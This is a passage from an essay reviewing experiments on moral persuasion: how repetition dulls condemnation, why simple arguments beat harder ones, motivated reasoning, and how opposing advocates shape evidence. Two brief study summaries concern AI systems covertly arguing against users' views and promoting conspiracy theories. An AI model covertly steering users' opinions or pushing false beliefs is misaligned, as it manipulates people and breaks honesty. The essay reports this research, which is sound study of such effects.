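Participants in such experiments usually read all the descriptions within a few minutes, so the effect might not occur outside the laboratory. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron tested this in 2021 by sending news headlines to people's phones for 15 days. People received five headlines a day, two hours apart, and replied with how interesting they found each one. Some headlines described invented wrongdoing by companies, such as a cosmetics firm harming animals, and each of these arrived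 between one and 15 times. On day 16, 607 people rated eight of the invented headlines they had received and eight they had never seen.

Repeated headlines received an average unethicality rating of 79.40 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 80.85 for new ones. The repeated headlines also seemed truer, at 51.12 compared with 47.33, although all of them were false. Both effects occurred even though Pillai and colleagues had told participants that they might have seen some of the headlines before.

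Early repetitions mattered more than later ones. In the statistical models, when someone saw a headline for the *n*th time, her ratings had changed from those of a new headline by

truth: +1.49 × ln(n)

unethicality: −0.80 × ln(n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. By the second viewing, the headline has gained about 1.0 point of truth and lost 0.6 points of unethicality. By the sixteenth, the changes are about 4.1 and 2.2 points. An advocate who says something twice gets a quarter of what she would get by saying it sixteen times, and bores the judge less.

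A wrong can become more believable and seem less bad at the same time. This may be surprising, since a real wrong ought to upset people more than a fictional one. Pillai and colleagues speculate that people look harder for excuses when they think the wrong really happened, because they want to believe that the world is just. Their data only weakly supported this, and the loss of anger explained much more of the change.

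#### When the repetition comes from different sources

A reader who sees ten newspapers report the same misconduct learns that ten editors thought it serious. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, studied this in five preregistered experiments with 3,939 people. They proposed that repetition dulls people's anger but can also suggest that the act is notorious, which should make people condemn it more. In two of the experiments, reported in the online supplement, each repeat of a headline came from a different source, which was a news outlet in one experiment and a social media user in the other.

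| Experiment | New wrongs | Repeated wrongs | Difference | dz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillai and colleagues: text messages, 607 people | 80.85 | 79.40 | −1.45 | −0.12 |
| Brady and Effron: different news outlets, 1,003 people | 70.52 | 68.65 | −1.87 | −0.11 |
| Brady and Effron: different social media users, 807 people | 75.67 | 72.58 | −3.09 | −0.15 |

(The dz in the last column is the within-subjects version of Cohen's d. Two of Effron's earlier experiments with similar headlines found a difference of about 3 points and a dz of −0.25.)

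In both of these experiments, the loss of anger seems to have affected judgments more than the impression that the wrong was notorious. In another experiment, Brady and Effron told participants that each repeated wrong had attracted over a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled people's feelings, but it no longer made their judgments milder. The two processes apparently offset each other within each person, so an unchanged judgment doesn't prove that repetition had no influence.

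These effects are small. Different people's ratings of the same headline had a standard deviation of 27 to 29 points in the two supplementary experiments, which makes the ordinary d about 0.06 for the news outlets and 0.11 for the social media users. If judges were evenly split over whether to condemn someone, repetition would raise the share who acquit from 50% to about 53% or 55%. The wrongs in these experiments were also bad enough that nearly everyone still condemned them, and Pillai and colleagues think repetition is unlikely to make a wrong seem right.

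Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert chatbot shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21.

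The covert chatbot made arguments when they became relevant, whereas Effron's participants reread the same description, so the two kinds of repetition aren't equivalent. A chatbot also has few chances to argue about a subject that seldom comes up. Still, an advocate with a good argument probably gains far more by making it openly once than by slipping it into everything she says.

### Does answering a charge make it stronger?

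Suppose the drug's advocate says that the screening programme would abandon ten dying patients. The screening advocate can hardly answer without mentioning the patients again. If repetition makes a charge more believable, his denial may help the drug's advocate.

The formulas from the texting experiment suggest that a reply does little harm by repeating the charge it answers. If the judge has already heard the charge twice, a third hearing raises its perceived truth by 1.49 × ln(3/2), or 0.6 points out of 100, and almost any sensible reply should do more good than that. The third hearing should also make the alleged wrong seem about 0.3 points less bad. An accuser would therefore do better to repeat a charge when the dispute is about whether the thing happened, and to stop once the judge accepts the facts and only has to decide how bad it was. Nobody disputes that the ten patients would lose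 the drug, so repetition should help their advocate less than she might expect.

More direct evidence shows that replies work, although it concerns factual beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued either for or against it. The system could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and arguing against the theory had no consistent advantage. But when people who had talked to the system arguing for the theory later received a correction, the increase in belief went away. A correction has to mention the theory it corrects, so any effect of that repetition was too small to sustain the increase.

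This is encouraging for anyone who has to answer a false charge. It is less informative about a charge that is true but one-sided, such as the one about the patients. The screening advocate's reply to that charge has to change how much weight the judge gives the fact, because there is no false belief to correct.

Effron's instruction to use reason instead of emotion is the most promising correction for the loss of anger. A neutral chair could give it before the debate, without using either advocate's speaking time. But it could make judges consistent by leading them to judge new wrongs as mildly as familiar ones, which may be too lenient, much as the lesson about identifiable victims made people less generous to Rokia. An opponent could instead ask the judge how she would have reacted if she were hearing about the act for the first time. Nobody seems to have tested that question, and asking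 people to imagine a different description did not reduce framing effects among the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied.

### When the better argument is harder to explain

Both advocates have a reason to use short arguments that the judge can remember and repeat to herself. If one gives a careful explanation and the other offers a slogan, the judge may find the slogan easier to understand and trust it more. So both may leave out qualifications that would help her. If they are equally good at this and their cases are equally easy to simplify, neither gains an advantage, but the judge hears worse arguments from both.

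Some cases are harder to simplify, however. Suppose the screening advocate's estimate of forty lives rests on the claim that patients whose disease is caught early live more than three times as long after diagnosis. This claim is short and impressive, and it can be true even if screening doesn't extend anyone's life. Imagine that the disease kills people at 70 whatever doctors do. If doctors find it at 60 with screening instead of 67 without it, patients live ten years after diagnosis instead of three, but they still die at the same age.

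The drug's advocate has an excellent reply, but the judge has to follow some arithmetic to understand it. Say that 70% of judges support screening after hearing the survival figure, and that only 40% would support it if they all understood the reply. If a share *f* of the judges follow the explanation and the rest ignore it, support for screening is

70 − 30*f* percent.

When half of the judges follow the case for the drug, screening wins with 55%, even though it would lose if everyone understood. The drug's advocate needs more than two-thirds of the judges to follow her to win. If two equally skilled advocates swapped sides, screening would still get 55%, so the conclusion with the simpler case has a built-in advantage. A better explainer might raise *f* to 0.7 and win narrowly, but she would need that extra skill just to make up for her harder material.

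The example doesn't depend on a bias toward easy claims, because a judge can't be persuaded by a reason she hasn't understood. Processing fluency could put the reply at a further disadvantage if even judges who understand it take its difficulty as a sign that something is wrong with it. The research on contrast and recall makes this plausible, especially when a difficult explanation comes straight after an easy claim. But those experiments varied the print or the number of arguments people had to think of. No study discussed here gave judges a simple moral argument and a better but more difficult reply, so both the existence and the size of the simple argument's advantage in real debates are inferences.

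Some evidence suggests that people don't simply prefer the shortest argument. Costello and colleagues note that AI systems seem to persuade people because they can present a lot of relevant evidence clearly, and Hackenburg and colleagues linked the AI's advantage over human experts to the larger amount of information it provided. Still, a large amount of information can be easy to follow. A list of twenty clear facts may take longer to read than the point about survival after diagnosis but require less thought.

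Extra sophistication doesn't always help, either. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that individually tailored AI messages and conversations with the AI were not much more persuasive than a single generic message. They didn't vary how difficult the reasoning was, so the drug's advocate has only a modest reason to keep her reply simple.

Her best option may be an honest short version: "They don't live longer, they just find out sooner." This removes most of her disadvantage in presentation, but it leaves the judge with two easy sentences that contradict each other and no way to choose between them without working through the ages herself. The judge could ask each advocate for a worked example and explain it back in her own words before giving a verdict. That takes time, and it works only if she can follow the reasoning.

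## Do people favour moral arguments whose conclusion they like?

A judge may want one side to win before either advocate has spoken, perhaps because her brother takes the drug or she once campaigned for screening. If she then judges that side's arguments more leniently, she is engaging in *motivated reasoning*. An advocate who knows about her preference can use it.

The usual explanation is that people check an argument more carefully when they dislike its conclusion. They accept weak support for a conclusion they like, but otherwise they look for flaws and usually find one, because most moral arguments contain at least one questionable step. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) describe a second possibility, that people change the standard they apply. For example, someone might judge a politician he dislikes by how politicians should behave,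 but one he likes by how other politicians actually behave.

People want to feel objective, so they need a reasonable-looking justification for believing what they want. Such a justification is easier to find when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is for moral questions. *Motivated Moral Reasoning* (Ditto, Pizarro and Tannenbaum, 2009) distinguishes two ways a wish can change a moral judgment. The wish can affect how responsible someone seems for an act, or which moral principle people use to evaluate it.

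### Does the victim's name change the principle?

Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, tested how people choose which moral principle to apply. They first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should matter when someone decides whether to harm him for a greater good. Of these students, 87% said race should not matter, and liberals and conservatives did not clearly differ.

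Another 88 students read one of two versions of the footbridge case in which someone throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. In one, the man was called Tyrone Payton and his death saved members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other, he was called Chip Ellsworth III and his death saved members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students rated the act and said how far they agreed with general principles, such as that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save a larger number.

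Liberal students were more willing to accept the sacrifice, and the principles behind it, when the victim was Chip. For a student one standard deviation more liberal than the sample average, the regression gives a difference between the two versions of about d = 1.0, with a margin of error of about 0.6. More conservative students gave much the same answers in both versions.

A second experiment, with 176 people, described someone deciding whether to throw a badly injured man, who was certain to die, off an overcrowded lifeboat. Only the man's name varied. The same pattern appeared, with a d of about 0.5 for liberals. When the researchers asked some participants whether they would have answered differently if the man had been of another race, 92% said no.

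Conservatives showed the bias when the subject was the Iraq War. They were more willing to excuse an attack that killed innocent civilians when Americans had killed Iraqis than when Iraqi insurgents had killed Americans. Liberals showed no reliable difference.

These experiments were small, and the evidence is weaker than five positive results might suggest. In four of the five, the p-value for the main prediction was between 0.03 and 0.05, only just low enough to count as significant. If the effects were real and the experiments large enough to detect them reliably, we would expect more of the p-values to be much lower. One of the four also had people unscramble sentences containing words such as "flag" and "patriots", and many experiments with that kind of subtle prompt have failed to replicate.

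The experiment that matters most for debates had only 38 participants, who judged both versions of the footbridge case in turn. Liberals who read about Tyrone first tended to reject sacrificing him, and then rejected sacrificing Chip too. Those who read about Chip first were more accepting of the sacrifice, and remained so when they read about Tyrone. Across all participants, the first and second answers correlated at 0.98, and everyone said that race shouldn't count.

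These results suggest that a judge's answer won't change if an opponent swaps the names to expose her bias. She will apply the same principle to both men and conclude that she is impartial, although she might have chosen the other principle if she had heard about the other man first. The advocate who picks the first example may therefore influence the principle she chooses as well as her verdict on that example.

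### Evidence about the death penalty

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment on motivated reasoning in 1979. They chose 48 Stanford students, half strongly in favour of capital punishment and half strongly against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. For each study, the students read a summary of the results, then the methods, some criticisms and the researchers' replies, and rated how convincing the study was on a scale from −8 to 8.

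Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got very similar results.

| How convincing was the study? | In favour, 1979 | Against, 1979 | In favour, replication | Against, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found that executions deter murder | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Found that they don't | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

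In the original experiment, the students' reports suggest that the details gave them something to object to. After reading only the summary of the study that found deterrence, students who opposed the death penalty said they had moved 0.4 points towards it. After also reading the methods and criticisms, they said the study had moved them 0.9 points away. Students in favour showed a similar reversal with the other study. The reversals did not recur in the replication, where opponents said that even the summary had moved them further against the death penalty.

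Lord and his colleagues also concluded that balanced evidence drives people further apart, but this has held up less well. They based it on each group saying that its opinion had become stronger after reading both studies. Everyone had read the same mixture, so there was no group to compare them with. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different combinations of studies, people moved towards whatever evidence they read. Even among those with extreme opinions, each study that found no deterrence lowered belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale.

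The students in 1979 also estimated their own change of opinion. No replication that measured opinions before and after has found that the two sides moved apart on average. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that some people, but not many, become more extreme after reading mixed evidence.

So people can call an unwelcome study unconvincing and still learn something from it. A hostile judge's criticism of the evidence is not enough reason for an advocate to give up.

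### How large is the bias?

Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, combined 51 experiments involving 18,815 American participants. In each experiment, people evaluated otherwise identical information that favoured either their own political side or the other. In one of the best-known designs, Democrats and Republicans read the same welfare policy, and the researcher changed only which party in Congress supposedly backed it.

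People preferred the version that suited them, with an average correlation of 0.245 (interval 0.208 to 0.280), or a d of about 0.5. Liberals and conservatives were almost equally biased, at 0.235 and 0.255. Results of individual experiments ranged from almost zero to nearly 0.7.

The average effect was 0.266 in published experiments and 0.139 in the nine unpublished ones, so the true effect may be smaller than the overall average. If half of judges would accept an argument that went against their own side, the overall average implies that about 71% would accept the same argument if it favoured their side. The unpublished average implies about 62%.

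These biases would roughly offset each other on a panel with equal numbers from each party, but one advocate would have an advantage if almost all the judges belonged to the same party.

### When is it reasonable to distrust an unwelcome argument?

People usually both believe their political views and want them to be true. Someone with good reason to think that executions deter murder will be surprised by a study that finds the opposite, and surprise is a reason to suspect a mistake. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the standard experiments often can't separate the effect of wanting a conclusion to be true from the effect of already believing it. When researchers switch a study's result or a policy's sponsor, they change how plausible the study or policy looks as well as how welcome it is.

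A short calculation with Bayes's theorem shows how this works. Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that executions deter murder, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. Neither cares which is true. Both think a new study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a worthless one gets it 50% of the time. The study reports that executions deter murder.

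If the study is sound, Ann expected that result with probability

(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74

and Ben expected it with probability

(0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.26

Ann and Ben both give the result a probability of 0.5 if the study is worthless. The chance that the study is sound is therefore 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), or 60%, for Ann and 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5), or 34%, for Ben.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
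| Belief in deterrence before the study | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that the study is sound, after seeing the result | 60% | 34% |
| Belief in deterrence after the study | 90% | 37% |

Ben thinks much less of the study than Ann does, but the result still makes him more confident in deterrence. If a second study of the same kind reported the opposite, each would return to their original level of confidence. This is close to what Guess and Coppock found, and it can happen without anyone wanting a particular conclusion to be true.

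Ditto and colleagues reply that someone's opinion of the death penalty shouldn't affect her rating of a particular study's methods, because the quality of the methods doesn't depend on the result. That is right if she can see everything that matters about the methods. Ben used the result as a clue to quality because he couldn't inspect the study himself. Participants in the death penalty experiments read roughly a page of description, so they could probably see some of what mattered but not all of it.

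Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto tried to separate preferences from beliefs in four experiments with 4,010 people, reported in *Of preferences and priors* (2024). They compared people who rated politically relevant research without knowing its results with people who knew them. They also measured separately whether people believed a policy works and whether they supported it. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, both beliefs and preferences contributed to the bias. But the two are still hard to separate, because someone may believe that a policy works partly because she supports it.

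#### Judging and arguing

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested for motivated reasoning by using the order of information, which shouldn't affect a Bayesian's final belief. But if learning which party supports a proposal makes someone want the proposal to be good, we'd expect her to read the arguments differently when she learns about the party first.

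In the first experiment, people evaluated real American ballot proposals. Learning that members of their own party supported a proposal influenced them more than twice as much as reading a reason in its favour. The effect was no different whether they learned this before or after reading the reasons, so there was no sign that party loyalty had changed how they read the reasons.

In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Those who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal if they had to argue for it rather than against it. For those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Knowing their side while they read seems to have changed how they took in the information.

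This is fairly good news for debates, because judges evaluate arguments rather than making them. It also gives institutions a reason not to let judges defend a position before the hearing. But the proposals all had supporters and opponents in both parties, so they may not have mattered much to anyone's identity. The first experiment could also detect only a wish that the endorsement itself produced. The order in which someone reads about abortion, for example, won't reveal strong feelings she already has about it.

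#### Rejecting a premise because of where it leads

The Bayesian objection applies to moral arguments too. If an argument's premises guarantee its conclusion, a judge can't consistently be more confident in the premises together than in the conclusion. Suppose an advocate argues that we should always do what saves the most lives, and that a surgeon should therefore kill a healthy person for his organs. A judge who gives that conclusion a 5% chance of being right can give the premises together no more than 5%. She may have found the premise about saving lives attractive at first, but she can reasonably give it up once she learns what it implies.

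It is better evidence of bias if someone accepts a premise when it supports a conclusion they like and rejects the same premise when it doesn't. Uhlmann and colleagues looked for this pattern, and the Bayesian objection has less force against their results because hardly anyone thinks a victim's name is evidence about whether it is right to kill one person to save many. Liberals may have suspected the man who threw the victim named Tyrone of racism, but that would be a reason to condemn him, not to reject the general principle.

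### Do reasons change a moral verdict?

*Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which people chose between two options in a moral dilemma, then read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both. Reading only opposing reasons made people a little more likely to switch than reading only supporting ones. But most people kept their first choice whichever reasons they read, and they rated the reasons on their own side more favourably.

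The people who read both sets of reasons were much like a judge who has made up her mind before a debate. Some of their resistance could be reasonable, by the argument about premises, since someone who has thought about a dilemma may already have considered the reasons on the list. Rehren (2020) studied moral judgments that did change over time and found that people's reasons couldn't easily explain those changes either.

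Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene had more success persuading people with an argument in 2012. The researchers gave participants a story about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex and use contraception, and one of two arguments that this was acceptable. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, which weren't a risk here. The weak one was that the act would add to the love in the world. The strong argument persuaded participants more than the weak one only if they had to wait two minutes before answering.

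Paxton's result comes from one experiment on one unusual story, and nobody argued the other side. It may differ from Stanley's results because of when people heard the argument. Paxton's participants heard it before giving a verdict, and many learned something new from it about their own reaction, whereas Stanley's had already committed themselves to a position. If that is the explanation, the organisers of a debate should not ask the judge for her opinion until both advocates have finished.

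Thinking more doesn't always lead people to the same kind of answer. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reports experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral rules, such as the rule against killing. The researchers didn't control which reasons people thought of, so they couldn't tell what sort of reasoning had this effect.

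### Are professional judges different?

Dan Kahan and his co-authors gave the same two problems to 253 sitting American judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In each problem, participants had to decide how a statute applied to a case. One case was about littering and the other about disclosing information, and the researchers had designed both problems to provoke political bias.

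In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016), members of the public disagreed about legal questions along cultural lines, and law students did so a little less. Professional judges and lawyers gave answers that did not follow their cultural values. But the same professional judges split along cultural lines over the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience teach people to notice what matters in a legal case, but that this skill doesn't keep their cultural values from influencing their judgments outside the law.

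The result can be reconciled with *Heart Versus Head*, in which sympathy swayed professional judges, because liking a particular person is different from being loyal to a political group, and training could help with one and not the other. Neither result gives much reason to think that a professional judge would be impartial about the ten patients. Lawyers largely agree on how to read a statute, but there is no comparable method for deciding how many lives outweigh a promise, so her training helps her less in a moral dispute.

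### What can an opponent do?

The simplest thing the screening advocate can do is find flaws that the judge didn't look for. If she likes the drug advocate's conclusion, she may accept a doubtful claim about a promise without asking whether anyone made that promise. The screening advocate has a reason to ask because he wants to win. His objection doesn't make her less biased, and she will probably examine it more strictly than the claim it answers. But some objections are hard to dismiss, such as one backed by a letter showing that the hospital promised only one year of treatment.

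Facts of this kind seem to help more than asking people to think harder. In two large experiments on party endorsements, reported in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, information about a policy weakened the endorsement's influence, but effortful thinking alone did not.

An opponent's tone may also matter. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) states its main finding in its title. An opponent who mocks the judge's party while presenting his evidence could make that evidence less persuasive.

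#### Considering the opposite

In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston returned to the death penalty studies to see what might reduce the bias. Telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible didn't help. Other participants had to ask themselves, as they evaluated each study, whether they would have given it the same rating if it had found the opposite. This removed the difference between the ratings of death penalty supporters and opponents.

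An advocate could easily adapt the question. The screening advocate might ask, "If the hospital had promised the screening, and the drug would save forty people, would you still say that the promise decides it?" The judge then has to evaluate the principle with the benefits reversed. If she answers honestly, this should correct her judgment however attractive her favoured conclusion is.

A judge should ask early whether he would rate an argument the same way if it supported the opposite conclusion. The people in the lifeboat experiment answered a similar question after giving their verdicts, and nearly all of them denied that race would have made a difference. Someone who has already chosen a principle can apply it consistently to the imagined case and feel reassured. Lord and his colleagues had people ask the question while they were still evaluating the evidence, which may be why it worked.

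The debate format could go further and hide which side a principle favours. Before hearing about the drug or the screening, the judge might have to say how many additional lives would justify breaking a promise of treatment. She might also assess the method behind the estimate of forty before learning the estimate, as some of Celniker and Ditto's participants did with research findings. This kind of blinding works only for parts of a case that make sense on their own, and a judge who follows the news may guess the information being withheld.

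#### Are people better at judging other people's arguments?

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. In their view, people are biased and lazy when they produce reasons for their own opinions but more demanding when they evaluate someone else's reasons. If so, motivated reasoning is less of a problem when opponents can answer each other.

In an experiment by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues (2016), people solved reasoning problems and gave arguments for their answers. They later evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it supported a wrong answer.

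Those problems had correct answers, and moral questions may be different. In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of their book *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that morality is a new challenge for their theory, since even sound arguments might not change people's minds on moral questions. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* reports that people have difficulty judging an argument separately from their opinion of its conclusion. It probably matters whether the judge already has a side. A judge without one is evaluating other people's arguments and should be fairly demanding of both sides, while a judge who has one will treat the arguments for it much as she treats her own.

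The advocates are in the worse position. According to Little and Nunnari's results, someone who has to argue for the drug will start to believe in it and may overlook the weaknesses of her case. The judge can't rely on her to disclose them, even if she is honest, and so needs an opponent who is looking for them.

#### Fitting the case to the judge's values

An advocate can also make his conclusion more welcome to the judge without trying to reduce her bias. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer call this *moral reframing*. In their experiments, conservatives became more favourable to same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans, and liberals became more favourable to military spending after reading that the army helps poor people and minorities get ahead. Hutmacher and colleagues give the similar example of a conservative who may find climate policies easier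 to accept as a way to protect God's creation than as a response to the limits of capitalism.

Reframing is a kind of emphasis framing, so it isn't always clear that a judge who responds to it has made a mistake. If she cares about patriotism and the fact about the couples is true, she has learned something relevant to her values. *The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations* (2010) argues that much of the research on matching messages to people shows only that they prefer arguments for actions that would bring about things they want, which would hardly be worth testing if stated plainly.

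Reframing an argument to fit the judge's values leaves those values unexamined. If she cares too much about loyalty and too little about fairness, both advocates will appeal to loyalty, and neither will mention that her priorities might be wrong. Ordinary people seem to be bad at reframing. When Feinberg and Willer asked people to write an argument that would persuade the other side, fewer than one in ten appealed to the other side's values. A professional advocate who has studied the judge would probably do much better.

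#### When everyone shares the prejudice

Suppose all the judges believe, wrongly, that smokers deserve less help. The drug's advocate points out that most of her ten patients never smoked, and gains eight points. The screening advocate says the same about the forty people he would save, and also gains eight points. The appeals offset each other, so both sides have 50%.

He could say instead that smoking shouldn't count. If he persuades a share *s* of the judges, they will ignore her appeal, but it will still work on the rest. Support for screening is then

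50 − 8(1 − *s*) percent.

If he persuades 30% of the judges, screening yields 44.4%. Even if he persuades every judge, he only gets back to 50%, so he has no reason to try. The same is true for her, and both sides exploit the prejudice.

He does have a reason to challenge it if it hurts only his side. Suppose that most of the forty smoke and none of the ten do, so that screening starts at 42%. Challenging the prejudice then gives him

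42 + 8*s* percent,

which is 44.4% if he again persuades 30% of the judges. But he might do better by flattering them. If he can gain three points by saying that screening rewards people who take responsibility for their health, he gets 45% without telling anyone that they are prejudiced.

His calculation would change if the judges didn't all think alike. A remark about smokers that wins eight points from a panel that looks down on smokers could lose votes on a panel where half the members smoke. Both advocates would then have a reason to leave the remark out, and one might find it worthwhile to object if the other made it anyway.

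## What happens when each side has an advocate?

In the 1970s, John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind of the University of North Carolina compared the use of opposing advocates with other ways of presenting a case. British and American courts use an *adversary* system, in which each side finds and presents its own evidence. In the *inquisitorial* systems of continental Europe, the professional judge does most of the questioning. Defenders of the adversary system say it stops judges from making up their minds too early and uncovers more of the facts.

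### Can two advocates weaken a judge's expectations?

Their 1972 experiment tested the claim about early conclusions. College students heard about a man who had used force against an attacker in a tavern, and decided whether he had gone beyond lawful self-defence. According to Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, they heard fifty short statements of fact, half suggesting that the force was justified and half that it wasn't. In the adversary version, a student at a table marked "prosecution" read the damaging facts and another at a table marked "defense" read the favourable ones. In the other version, one person read all fifty, still in two blocks.

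According to Diamond and Zeisel, the researchers led half of the students to expect the man to be guilty by reading them a series of cases in which the same kind of conduct had usually been unlawful. These students convicted significantly more often when one person read everything. Among the other students, the number of readers made no significant difference to verdicts. Neither account gives the conviction rates, so the size of the difference is unclear.

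The difference was largest halfway through, among students who had heard only the damaging facts. The defence had not spoken yet, so its reply can't explain why these students were less swayed by their expectation in the adversary version. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people expect an advocate to be one-sided and discount what he tells them, but examine a neutral speaker's facts less critically. If so, some of the benefit came from labelling the speaker as an advocate. A judge might get the same benefit from a single speaker if she knew that he had to argue for one side.

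Damaska objects that the students weren't weighing evidence, because they apparently took all fifty statements as true. He thinks the experiment was closer to a test of closing speeches. His objection is serious if we want to know how courts should establish facts, but it makes the experiment more relevant to moral disputes. The two advocates in the case of the ten patients may also agree on every fact, and whether a man's violence was justified is close to a moral question.

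Damaska also objects that nobody knew the right verdict, so the students who followed their expectation may have been correct. The earlier cases may even have taught them something about where the law draws the line, which would be a reason to convict. This objection applies to moral disputes as well. He adds that the facts were perfectly balanced, so a small influence could decide the verdict. With forty facts on one side and ten on the other, a second advocate might have made no difference.

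*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) reports a more recent experiment on judges who already had strong opinions. They judged disputed claims about COVID-19 with help from either two AI systems arguing opposite sides or a single AI adviser. People judged the claims more accurately after a debate, and those with mainstream beliefs about the disease benefited more than those who distrusted the mainstream view. The researchers could check the answers to these factual questions, so the result doesn't show that a debate would improve a moral verdict. But it suggests that a second advocate may help least when the judge's expectations are furthest from the truth.

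### Why the weaker side searches harder

Advocates also influence which facts the judge hears. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), 104 first-year law students investigated a case in which a man stabbed a friend who had just knocked him to the floor. The students bought facts with points that they believed would affect their pay. Each new fact cost more points than the last, just as evidence usually gets harder to find the longer someone looks. The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

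Half of the students were advocates for a client and believed that winning would raise their pay. The rest were neutral investigators, whose job was to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers also told each student which role the person on the other side had, and varied whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts favoured the student's side.

Advocates searched harder than neutral investigators only when most of the facts were against them. In that position, an advocate facing another advocate bought 27.5 facts on average, while neutral investigators bought about 20. When 75% of the facts favored an advocate who faced another advocate, he bought only 17.

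Lind and colleagues then paired the students to see what a judge would have heard from each pair. The table shows the approximate share of facts favouring one side, called side A.

| Share of discovered facts favouring A | Passed on by two neutral investigators | Passed on when only A has an advocate | Passed on by two opposing advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
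| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

A single advocate facing a neutral investigator shifted the record towards his client by about ten percentage points, whatever the facts were. Two opposing advocates cancelled each other out when the facts were evenly divided, but made the weaker case look stronger than it was when the facts favoured one side.

The difference in effort explains nearly all of this. Advocates passed on few facts that hurt their own client, so we can get a good estimate by assuming that they passed on none. The weaker side then contributes 27.5 × 0.25 ≈ 6.9 facts and the stronger side 17 × 0.75 ≈ 12.8. The weaker side's share is

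6.9 / (6.9 + 12.8) ≈ 35%,

very close to the 36% that Lind and colleagues observed. If both advocates had searched equally hard, the share would have stayed at 25%.

However, every kind of pair, including opposing advocates, gave the judge about 18 to 20 different facts, with no significant difference between them. This is evidence against the claim that the adversary system brings more facts to light.

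#### When does the extra searching help the judge?

Whether opposing advocates inform the judge more accurately than neutral investigators depends on why the discovered facts were uneven. Suppose that 25% of them favour the drug. If the full record is evenly divided and the investigators happened to find an unrepresentative part of it, neutral investigators would give the judge a figure that is 25 points too low, while opposing advocates would report 36%, which is 14 points too low. But if 25% of the full record also favours the drug, the neutral report is right and the advocates' report is 11 points too high.

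Let *p* be the probability that the full record is even, and assume that these are the only two possibilities. The average error is

neutral investigators: 25*p*

opposing advocates: 14*p* + 11(1 − *p*) = 11 + 3*p*

The advocates do better only if the uneven facts are more likely than not to be misleading (*p* > 1/2).

Bad luck alone will rarely make them that misleading. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking the two kinds of record are equally likely, then draws twenty facts at random and finds that five favour the drug. By Bayes's theorem, the chance that the full record is even falls to about 7%. But investigators don't draw facts at random. They can ask the ten patients what the drug does for them, but they can't interview the forty people whom screening would save. If the evidence for one side is harder to find, an advocate who keeps looking may give the judge a truer picture than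 a neutral investigator who stops early.

Nobody in this experiment gave a verdict, so we don't know how much the altered record would have mattered. A judge who goes by the number of facts would lean towards the weaker case, though she could correct for this if she knew how long each advocate had searched. A judge who weighs the facts by importance would be harder to mislead, especially in a moral dispute, where one broken promise may matter more than nine minor inconveniences.

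Diamond and Zeisel doubt that real lawyers would behave like the students, who had only one case each. A busy lawyer might spend less time on a case that looks hopeless and more on one she can win. The weaker side would then search less, and the judge would hear an even more uneven record than the investigators found.

#### Does an opponent make advocates more candid?

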